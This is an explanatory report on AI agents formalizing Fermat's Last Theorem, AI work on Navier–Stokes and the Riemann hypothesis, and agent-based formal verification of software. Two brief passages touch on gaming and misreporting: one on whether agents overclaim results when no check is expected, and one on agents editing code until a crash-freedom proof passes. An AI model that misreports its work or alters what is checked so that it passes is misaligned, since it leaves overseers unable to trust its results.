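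Buzzard wondered on his blog whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web estimated $300,000 by applying Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million tokens to the output. That estimate excludes the tokens the agents read. RepoProver's agents read about 150 tokens for every token they wrote, and reading accounted for nearly all of the cost at list prices. The Fermat run could therefore have cost several times more than $300,000 at list prices, though Anthropic spends less to run its own model than it charges customers.

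### What people supplied

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, reports that people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. For example, Peng told the agents that the "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and told them to push to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

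Prove2Me normally requires a person to confirm the goal, every definition it needs and the main lemmas before work starts. An agent that has not seen the source helps by translating each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics. In the Fermat run, agents wrote and reviewed all the intermediate statements. This was much less risky than it would have been for most research theorems, because the goal involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. A person can read it in a few seconds, and a mistake in an intermediate definition can't change its meaning.

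The agents also drew on earlier human work. They built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and the formalization for regular primes. Those files are a tiny share of about 60,000, but they include part of the machinery for the central step in Wiles's argument. The agents followed the Imperial project's blueprint for the opening of the proof and used Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's exposition as a plan for the whole.

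The Next Web's summary that human input was "two sentences" understates it, because people also decided to abandon the earlier way of working and move to a new platform, which may have been their most important contribution. Even so, the agents had much more freedom than in most earlier projects. FormalFlow's supervisors set the milestones, whereas here the agents broke a published argument into some 30,000 statements of their own and had to develop large areas of background theory that the argument assumes.

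### What the agents did from day to day

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the timeline, and Claude chose most of the excerpts in it. Anthropic did not independently verify the mathematical claims in the excerpts. They are good evidence that certain things happened but poor evidence of how often, because the selection could easily omit an agent that wasted two days on a hopeless idea.

The main dates, in US Eastern time, were these:

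| Date | What the agents had proved |
|---|---|
| 7 August | The existence of certain auxiliary primes that Wiles's argument needs |
| 8 August | About 2,100 theorems, including one case of Mazur's theorem |
| 11 August | The part of Mazur's theorem that the proof needs |
| 12 August | More than 10,000 theorems |
| 14 August | The central step of Ribet's argument |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | The part of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem that the proof needs |
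| 17 August, 10:00 pm | Ribet's level lowering, the central step of Wiles's argument and Fermat's Last Theorem |

The last three results closed within the same minute, because they all depended on the same final open card.

#### Estimates

The agents shared a plan with estimates of how long each part would take, and many of the estimates were far too long. On the morning of 11 August, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. By mid-afternoon the agents had cut this to between days and a week, and they finished at 9:40 that evening. On 16 August an agent completed a step of the Langlands–Tunnell part in two hours and 16 minutes, after another agent had estimated that it would take "weeks". The agent that completed the step explained that a proof it had written at least two days earlier already contained the hard part "in disguise".

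Some estimates rose. On 10 August an agent checked a lemma that a colleague had rated at a few days and found that, as stated, it depended on Ribet's level lowering, which the agents had rated at months. It also noticed that the Frey curve did not need the general lemma. The agents finished level lowering a week later, so the estimate of months was wrong, but the agent was right that the lemma depended on a much larger task. The estimates look like guesses about how long a human team would take, and they were probably more useful for ranking tasks than for predicting when they would be finished.

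#### Changes of route

On the third day, an agent was relying on the claim that the coefficients in certain series have bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong. The first agent checked it on an example, which in simplified form is

1 / (*p*/*q* + 1) = *q*/*p* − *q*²/*p*² + *q*³/*p*³ − ...

The denominators are *p*, *p*², *p*³ and so on, so they grow without limit. The agent dropped its planned proof, but noted that the statement might still be true.

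Two days later, an agent needed to classify line bundles, a kind of geometric object, on a shape made of two lines glued together at several points. It first tried the general theory of sheaves and got stuck. It then described the same objects with pairs of polynomials, one on each line, whose values at each gluing point agree up to a fixed factor. This turned a geometric problem into algebra that was much easier to write in Lean.

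An agent also has to judge when to drop a good idea. On 15 August, one found what it called a "beautiful route" to a lemma by counting the zeros of a function on a circle. It checked that the count still worked with repeated zeros, then saw that the theorem it needed wasn't available on the platform. Building it would have taken too long, so the agent returned to its original plan.

The agents did not always have a clear view of the whole argument. They built a correct proof of Mazur's theorem, several thousand theorems long, without first settling which of Mazur's arguments it followed. After the proof was finished, a human reviewer's remark led one agent to reread it and work this out. The proof followed the argument in Mazur's 1977 paper rather than the 1978 one that the agent thought people usually cite.

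#### False statements

Before an agent worked on a card, other agents usually checked whether its statement was true. According to Anthropic, this caught several false statements early. At 10:10 am on 15 August, an agent found one. By 12:54 pm, the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that contained it.

Reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a lemma that turned out to be false. A second agent had found a counterexample by computing a case for which the first had only given an argument, and no one had started writing a proof yet.

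In the longest excerpt on this subject, from that evening, a reviewer had approved a lemma on the mistaken assumption that if *r* times *F* equals *r* times *G*, then *F* equals *G*. This works for ordinary numbers, but the points of an elliptic curve behave more like hours on a clock, where twice 1 o'clock and twice 7 o'clock are both 2 o'clock. When another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument, found two separate errors, and concluded that it had to post a correction promptly. An agent had caught the same kind of mistake in its own reasoning less than three hours earlier, so this was probably a recurring weakness.

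A false lemma like this could not have made the final theorem wrong, because the kernel would never have accepted a proof of it. The reviews mainly saved time. Without them, agents might have spent hours trying to prove the lemma, and every theorem that depended on it would have stayed open.

#### The announcement to the team

Just after 10:00 pm on 17 August, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, and several agents queried the platform again to make sure. When a person on the team asked excitedly whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent reasoned that it should avoid overclaiming. It replied that the platform had checked each card separately, against only the statements of the cards it relied on, and that nobody had yet checked the whole proof. Until someone did, it wrote, the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The re-check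 later succeeded.

This was the right answer, and it is more careful than many human announcements. It was also easy to give, because the agents already expected a recheck the next morning and would have gained little by exaggerating. Claude may have chosen the excerpt because it reflects well on Claude. The excerpt is little evidence of what an agent would report if it expected no check.

### What is wrong with the code

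About two weeks after the run, someone asked Claude how its proof compared with the Imperial project's and what might keep it out of Mathlib. Claude gave a long, mostly unflattering list. The repository is public, so other people can check the figures.

Much of the code is duplicated. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. About a fifth of all lines in those files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. This duplication is a side effect of the design that made the run possible. Agents can search for cards, but a lemma that another agent proved inside the proof of a different card has no card of its own and is easy to miss. Proving it again takes only a few lines and doesn't disrupt other agents' work.

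The agents also proved Mazur's, Ribet's and the other major intermediate theorems only in the special cases that the argument uses. The repository's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compares parts of the code with the original papers. One AI agent reported the differences, and a second checked each report against the paper and the code. Asher found that some results apply only to Frey curves and that others use different definitions from the papers. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error. The restrictions don't affect the final theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use Ribet's theorem for another purpose will usually need the general version.

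The files break easily when Lean changes. Claude reported that moving the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, required changes to 26% of the proof files and individual repairs to 19%. The files broke even though nearly a third of the code, measured in bytes, consists of generated preambles that switch off parts of Lean's automation to keep each proof's surroundings stable. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on how much computing Lean may do, in some cases 2,000 times the default. A complete build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

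Finally, the code is very hard to read. The agents' comments mixed mathematics with notes about the project, so Anthropic removed them before publication. The supporting lemmas have machine-generated names. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two files in Mathlib. Anthropic has published a written walk-through of the proof, which helps with the main argument but can't realistically explain all half a million lemmas.

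Mathlib could not accept the code in this form, and its reviewers could not have kept up with it even if it were rewritten. The library had over 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026. The Next Web reports that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and that its human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of it is poor. Claude suggested that people could write general versions of the most useful parts for Mathlib, using the agents' files as a reference. There are many parts to choose from, because the agents had to build a good deal of theory that Mathlib lacks, including modular curves and their Jacobians.

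### Kevin Buzzard's assessment

Anthropic gave Buzzard the proof and access to a machine large enough to compile it. He compiled it, ran a standard checking tool and reported that the proof was correct. He counted over 13.4 million lines and found that the code takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

In his view, mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about mathematics from the result. He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the agents had followed the early literature and added nothing to it. But the theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had kept for about twenty years to track progress in formalization.

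Buzzard was far more impressed by what the run shows about formalization. If agents can formalize thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as it appears. This would make refereeing less painful and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. He is particularly curious about the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields, because he is not sure that all of its literature is sound.

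The agents proved only what they needed from the "thousands of pages." Fermat's Last Theorem is also unusually good material for them to formalize, because number theorists have studied the proof for thirty years and the agents could work from an exposition written by experts on it. A new paper may contain a real gap, and an agent then has to decide whether the paper is wrong or the agent has misunderstood it. The agents had little need to do this in the Fermat run, because the literature they followed was correct.

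Buzzard also told Anthropic that the proof shows such code is now "robust enough to be built upon". That is true within the project, where thousands of theorems rest on many layers of earlier ones, but many files broke in a single upgrade, so the code is less dependable for anyone who wants to build on it for years.

Buzzard still has work to do on his grant. He promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's agents did neither, and he thinks the company is unlikely to produce such a document.

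## The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs: how much the agents did alone

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had a published proof to follow. With an open problem, somebody has to find the argument first, and people can steer that search closely even if agents write all the Lean. The table lists four cases from 2026, starting with the one people directed least.

| Result | What people did during the search for an argument | Lean version |
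|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October results | In most cases, nothing after the first prompt | Complete for fewer than half |
| A bound on zeros of the zeta function (August) | Asked for a second attempt and sent encouragement | Made separately, by Claude and a staff member |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | Assigned versions of the problem, moved agents and passed ideas between groups | Made afterwards, by a weaker model |
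| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Guided the mathematics for weeks | The only published form of the proof |

### Hundreds of results, mostly from single prompts

On 6 October, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced a large set of new results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372, of which OpenAI described 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Quanta Magazine later counted 377. The company said most of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

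If that is right, an agent can find a new proof without anyone steering the search. A mathematician who suggests another approach when an agent is going wrong has contributed to the proof, but in most of these runs nobody had the chance to do that. People still chose the problems, but they didn't need to know in advance which ones would yield results. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got results on roughly 9% of them.

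It is harder to tell how much help the prompts contained. A single prompt can be one sentence that states the problem, or several pages that summarize the literature and suggest a method. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with condensed summaries of what the model tried.

The length of the runs is also mostly unknown. Each result took an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. That rules out teams of thousands of agents for the typical result. But the average would be the same if every run took three hours or if nine runs took one hour each and a tenth took 21. It doesn't show how long the hardest results took, and those are the most interesting for judging long-horizon autonomy.

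The average also seems to exclude failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours of computing, that is about 32 hours per result.

Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof according to Leech and colleagues, or about a third according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. For the rest, the agent's work ended with a prose argument that mathematicians have to check by reading. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

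### The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros, apart from some easily located "trivial" ones, lie on a single vertical line in the complex plane. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros do. An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but then raised that figure to 67.2%.

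Anthropic published more detail about this attempt than AI companies usually do. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, tested ideas against known zeros and checked one another's work. The whole attempt took two Claude Code sessions and 31 million output tokens.

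The result combines existing work in a new way. Hugh Montgomery's 1973 techniques for studying the zeros assumed the hypothesis was true, but other mathematicians recently found ways to use them without that assumption. Claude combined this research with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The main step is an inequality that gives a minimum number of positive entries in a list, using only the sum of the entries and the sum of their squares. For example, the list 3, 2, −1, 0 has a sum of 4, and its squares add up to 14. It must therefore have at least 4²/14, or about 1.1, positive entries, which means at least two. In Claude's argument, roughly speaking, zeros on the line correspond to positive entries and zeros off it to negative ones, and the two sums come from a calculation with primes.

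In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude stated the theorem that at least two thirds of the nontrivial zeros are on the line and are "simple", meaning not repeated. A refinement raises the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called this significant progress on a related problem and said that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

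Sumner's messages during the run were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The first version of Claude's paper says Sumner "guided the investigation", but Anthropic's description of the messages contains no mathematical guidance. Claude did need a person to ask for another attempt after 650 failures, and Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its doubts about whether it could make progress. A simple script like the one in Urban's topology project might have done almost as well.

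Claude also did much of its own checking. Subagents looked for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result, and proved it again from scratch. Claude then recommended that a human number theorist examine the paper. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, did so, while Claude worked with their colleague Eric Easley on the Lean version. So people were more closely involved in explaining and formalizing the argument than in finding it.

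### Navier–Stokes: managing ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

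OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of statements C and D of the problem. The paper describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up without limit as it shrinks, while a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

On 1 September, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set its new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, which would have given them access to earlier human work on the Navier–Stokes equations. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

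The staff steered the search several times. They gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so some agents were looking for a breakdown from the start. One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, without needing an outside force. The staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the other problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the other groups, including the one that found the proof. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

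The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the launch. Quanta Magazine describes them as both "autonomous" and under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions seem fair. None of the interventions OpenAI reports supplied a step of the proof. But seeing that the Euler solution could help with Navier–Stokes is a mathematical judgment, and a research supervisor who tells one student to read another's result contributes to what that student finds next. OpenAI did not report a run without these interventions, so their effect is unknown. Its public account also omits the prompts, although the company offered to show them to two other researchers working on related problems.

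Those two were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to Scientific American, they had spent about a year on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, using Anthropic's models to work through the possibilities, and proved on 15 August that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up when there is an outside force. OpenAI's agents needed two days for the version without a force. The models and methods were different, so this doesn't show that agents do better with less human direction.

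According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning of the method the pair had been using, but OpenAI denies this. The company says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, although it could not at first rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, some 4,000 times as many as Claude had used in the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The 10,000 agents averaged 13 million tokens each and about three messages an hour. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated in a blog post that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on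 all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

Writing the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long as finding it. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version, and OpenAI describes that model as significantly less capable than the one that found the argument. Formalizing was therefore the easier part of the job. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If so, GPT-6 Astra probably had to work out some of the mathematics itself rather than only translate the written proof.

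### The Riemann hypothesis: an expert and Claude

On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked on with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The main source on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

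By this account, Alpöge chose the direction. He had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a point where something similar might succeed for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The argument is derived from one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for certain curves that have only finitely many points. Stepanov's method limits the number of points by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, but if every zero has multiplicity 10, meaning that it counts ten times, the polynomial has at most 10 different ones. Multiplicity can be detected by taking derivatives. For example, (*x* − 1)² has a double zero at 1, and its derivative, 2(*x* − 1), is also zero there.

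Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it was unclear what multiplicity could mean in a problem about primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link acts as one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested using √*X* links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this is the line that would astonish other mathematicians.

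Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reads the note as crediting Claude with the whole idea of the chain. The passage that Mowshowitz quotes credits Claude specifically with the chain's length, and says that ideas from the toy setting "led us" to try a chain. So the choice of strategy may have been shared.

The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, a little under six weeks. In other accounts, the work took months, which is reasonable if they include the time Alpöge and Claude had already spent on other mathematics. The first entry is one of OpenAI's October results, an argument that an OpenAI model found, quite possibly from a single prompt. Alpöge, working closely with Claude, a competitor's model, used it as a starting point.

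Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because the work needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented expert. Claude did receive that guidance, but nobody has shown that it was necessary. The closest thing to a test is the August attempt, in which Claude had only encouragement and failed. That failure is only weak evidence for Marcus's view, because by November the October results were available, and Claude may have been a stronger model and had far more computing time.

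Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. He rejects a cynical reading of the timing, but readers may still want to discount some of the praise. According to Maier, Alpöge also writes openly that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. This less flattering admission is better evidence of what Claude did alone, because he could hardly have directed those parts step by step, though he could still have set goals for them or asked for another attempt.

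It is difficult to separate finding Alpöge's argument from writing it in Lean. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI had a proof on Saturday and a Lean version the next day. Alpöge published only Lean code, about 17 million uncommented lines containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, but decided not to publish it. Claude may have had a complete argument before it began the Lean code, or it may have discovered parts of the argument while trying to get the code to compile. The published account doesn't settle which happened.

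### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter version. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes it as a rewrite of the original that proves the same five theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for its generalization to related functions. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

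The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original. The theorems are the same, so most of the original's 17 million lines came from how Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof and were not needed to prove the theorems. The two new editions also differ in length by a factor of four, because one was written to save space and the other to help a reader.

This makes line counts nearly useless for comparing difficulty. The original Riemann proof was about 130 times as long as RepoProver's formalization of Grinberg's textbook, but the compact edition is only a little over half as long as that formalization. The length of a formal proof is an upper limit on the length the theorem requires, but it gives little indication of how much shorter a proof could be. The Fermat proof could presumably be much shorter too, because it contains so much duplicated code.

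A short proof can also come from a long search. Sernau's group started from a complete proof that Lean had already accepted, so they could cut and rearrange it and check each change. Alpöge and Claude had to find out whether a proof existed, and the count of 76,000 lines leaves out nearly all of that work.

The original count of 17 million lines is enough to show that Alpöge can't have supervised the code line by line. Reading that many lines at one per second, without stopping, would take 197 days, and the note's timeline covers six weeks. But Claude could have produced the same number of lines by choosing its own lemmas for weeks or by filling in thousands of small gaps that somebody else had laid out. Determining which happened requires the kind of record that Anthropic published in August, with the prompts, the number of sessions and the points at which a person stepped in.

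Elapsed time has a similar weakness. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's researchers announced on 9 November that agents could now do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days in the Fermat run.

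## Agents that prove properties of software

Before an agent can prove anything about a program, somebody has to write a specification, the formal statement to be proved. By contrast, mathematicians had agreed on the wording of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis long before any agent tried to prove them. The program being verified was written for another purpose and may not meet its specification, in which case there is no proof to find. A finished proof can also break when developers change the program.

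### A loop and its invariant

This C code adds up the first `n` numbers in an array `a`:

```c
int total = 0, i = 0;
while (i < n) {
  total = total + a[i];
  i = i + 1;
}
```

The specification is that, when the loop ends, `total` equals `a[0] + ... + a[n-1]`. Running the code on a few arrays can't establish this for all of them. A proof can, with the help of a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and is still true after every pass. Here is one that works:

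*total* is the sum of the first *i* numbers, and *i* ≤ *n*.

At the start, *i* and *total* are both 0, and the sum of no numbers is 0, so the invariant holds as long as *n* isn't negative. Suppose it holds before some pass. The pass adds `a[i]` to the total and increases *i* by 1, so the total is again the sum of the first *i* numbers. The pass happens only if *i* < *n*, so afterwards *i* is still at most *n*. When the loop stops, *i* < *n* is false but *i* ≤ *n* still holds, so *i* = *n* and the total is the sum of the first *n* numbers. The loop does stop, because *n* − *i* falls by 1 on every pass.

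This is a proof by induction on the number of passes. Checking it is routine, and the hard part is finding the invariant. Without the condition *i* ≤ *n*, the invariant would still be true but too weak to use, because it would not rule out *i* ending up larger than *n*.

Programmers who use Dafny, a language with a built-in automatic verifier, often have to write the invariants themselves, along with quantities such as *n* − *i* that show a loop will stop. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) points out that most developers have never learned the logic this requires, and proposes a tool that uses language models to add the missing lines.

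Suppose a developer later rewrites the loop to run backwards:

```c
int total = 0, i = n;
while (i > 0) {
  i = i - 1;
  total = total + a[i];
}
```

The result and the specification are the same. But the old invariant is usually false after the first pass, when *total* is the last number in the array. The new proof needs a different invariant: *total* is the sum of the numbers from position *i* onward, and *i* ≥ 0. So a change that no user would notice can still force somebody to repair the proof.

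Both versions also have a bug. An `int` in C usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a large enough sum will overflow. A proof that treats `int` as an ordinary whole number would be valid but miss the overflow. The array must also contain at least *n* numbers, or the code will read memory outside the array. A software proof is therefore always about a program running on a mathematical model of a machine, and anyone relying on the proof must trust the model as well as the specification.

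### The cost before agents

The usual point of comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Dafny gives a ratio of 8 to 1 for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

Language models began to change this in 2025. That year, Galois' essay *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps independently, which the writer found very surprising, but that it still needed the writer to act as its "project manager". In December, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, partly because people would want proofs instead of human review for AI-written code.

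### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random inputs to a library and checks for crashes. It can find bugs but can't rule them out, because even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values (about 3 × 10³⁸), too many for any computer to try.

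The team turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. The Russian technology news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the conversion from tests to specifications was automatic.

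This was a clever way to get specifications, because people had already written the tests and the same basic statement fits both image and font libraries. But the statement is weak. Proving it shows little about whether the library's output is correct, and a program that rejected every input would satisfy it unless the test happened to check for more.

Claude also changed some of the code. According to OpenNET, the proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If an agent may edit a program until it can prove that the program won't crash, somebody should check that the edited program still does its job. The proof also applies only to the fixed version, so it doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing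 proofs for targets that needed no changes, which avoids both problems.

Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format. The specification was the format's published standard, so a version that rejected valid files would not have met it.

#### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs total about 180 million lines, as *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) also reports. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion, perhaps counting more than the library proofs. The proofs are in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. For one binary, or compiled program, OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

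Part of the reason is that Claude worked on compiled code. After compilation, the loop above has no variables named `total` and `i`, only registers and memory addresses. Its invariant has to specify which registers hold the total and the position, and that nothing has overwritten the array. Proofs at this level don't depend on the compiler being correct, but a new compiler version can break them by rearranging the instructions. The specification stays the same, so an agent could generate the proof again. That would be a reasonable way to maintain proofs nobody plans to read, if it is cheap enough.

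#### Weeks against person-years

EconoTimes reports that the project took a few weeks, while seL4 took 20 person-years, and Claude wrote about 900 times as many lines of proof. This supports the claim that proof writing has become much faster, but the two projects differ too much to calculate the speedup. The seL4 team proved that a kernel does what a detailed specification says, which is much harder than proving that a test program doesn't crash. The team also had to work out how to verify a kernel, while Claude could draw on decades of published methods.

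Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove. The 123 libraries therefore include only successes, and they may be easier to verify than most software.

#### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe a program that has a fixed amount of memory and a single thread, so it does one thing at a time. In a program with several threads, one thread can change the array while another is adding it up, and the simple invariant above would no longer be enough. Many serious bugs in servers and operating systems arise this way. The proofs also don't cover entry points that the tests never call, or inputs of 64 MB and above.

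The programs run on a model of Linux and RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. Most people run these libraries on other processors, with different compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have published what Leip believes is the first proof that covers a whole Linux process running an ordinary 64-bit x86 program. They produced the proof by combining frontier models with expert human guidance.

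Still, an AI system acting in the world has no manual for its surroundings like the one for a processor, which describes what every instruction does.

### Leaving the specification to people

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding target, the software library behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person guides one agent in writing the specifications. A team of prover agents then works autonomously, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

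The agents wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the library's unmodified machine code for 64-bit Arm processors. Besides the absence of crashes, they proved security properties such as forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read old messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after an attacker has broken in.

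The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. A team of experts could read those 26,000 lines, though it would take a while. If those lines contained a mistake, such as defining too weak an attacker, the proofs would not reveal it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now generally choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with these choices, but the two large projects support their claim. Anthropic took its specifications from existing tests, and Google kept people involved in writing its own.

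Tolmach and Klaus's main example comes from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of a software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks. Tolmach and Klaus call the bugs real and the result good news, but they don't think it shows that the code is correct. The proofs were about Claude's Lean description of the code, which could have left out something important. This is a minor problem for finding bugs, because people can check each reported bug in the real code.

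Agents can also write the program and the proof together. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, an implementation of zlib that ten agents built and proved autonomously. An agent that writes its own code can replace a loop that is hard to verify with an easier one, whereas Claude could change the Linux kernel's version only to fix bugs. Success with new code is therefore weaker evidence that agents can verify software already in use.

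### RAIN: half an hour per theorem

The large projects had no control groups, so they can't show what made the agents succeed. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests on a smaller task. They took 100 random theorems from open-source Rocq projects, removed the proofs and asked agents to write new ones. Agents had at most 30 minutes per attempt.

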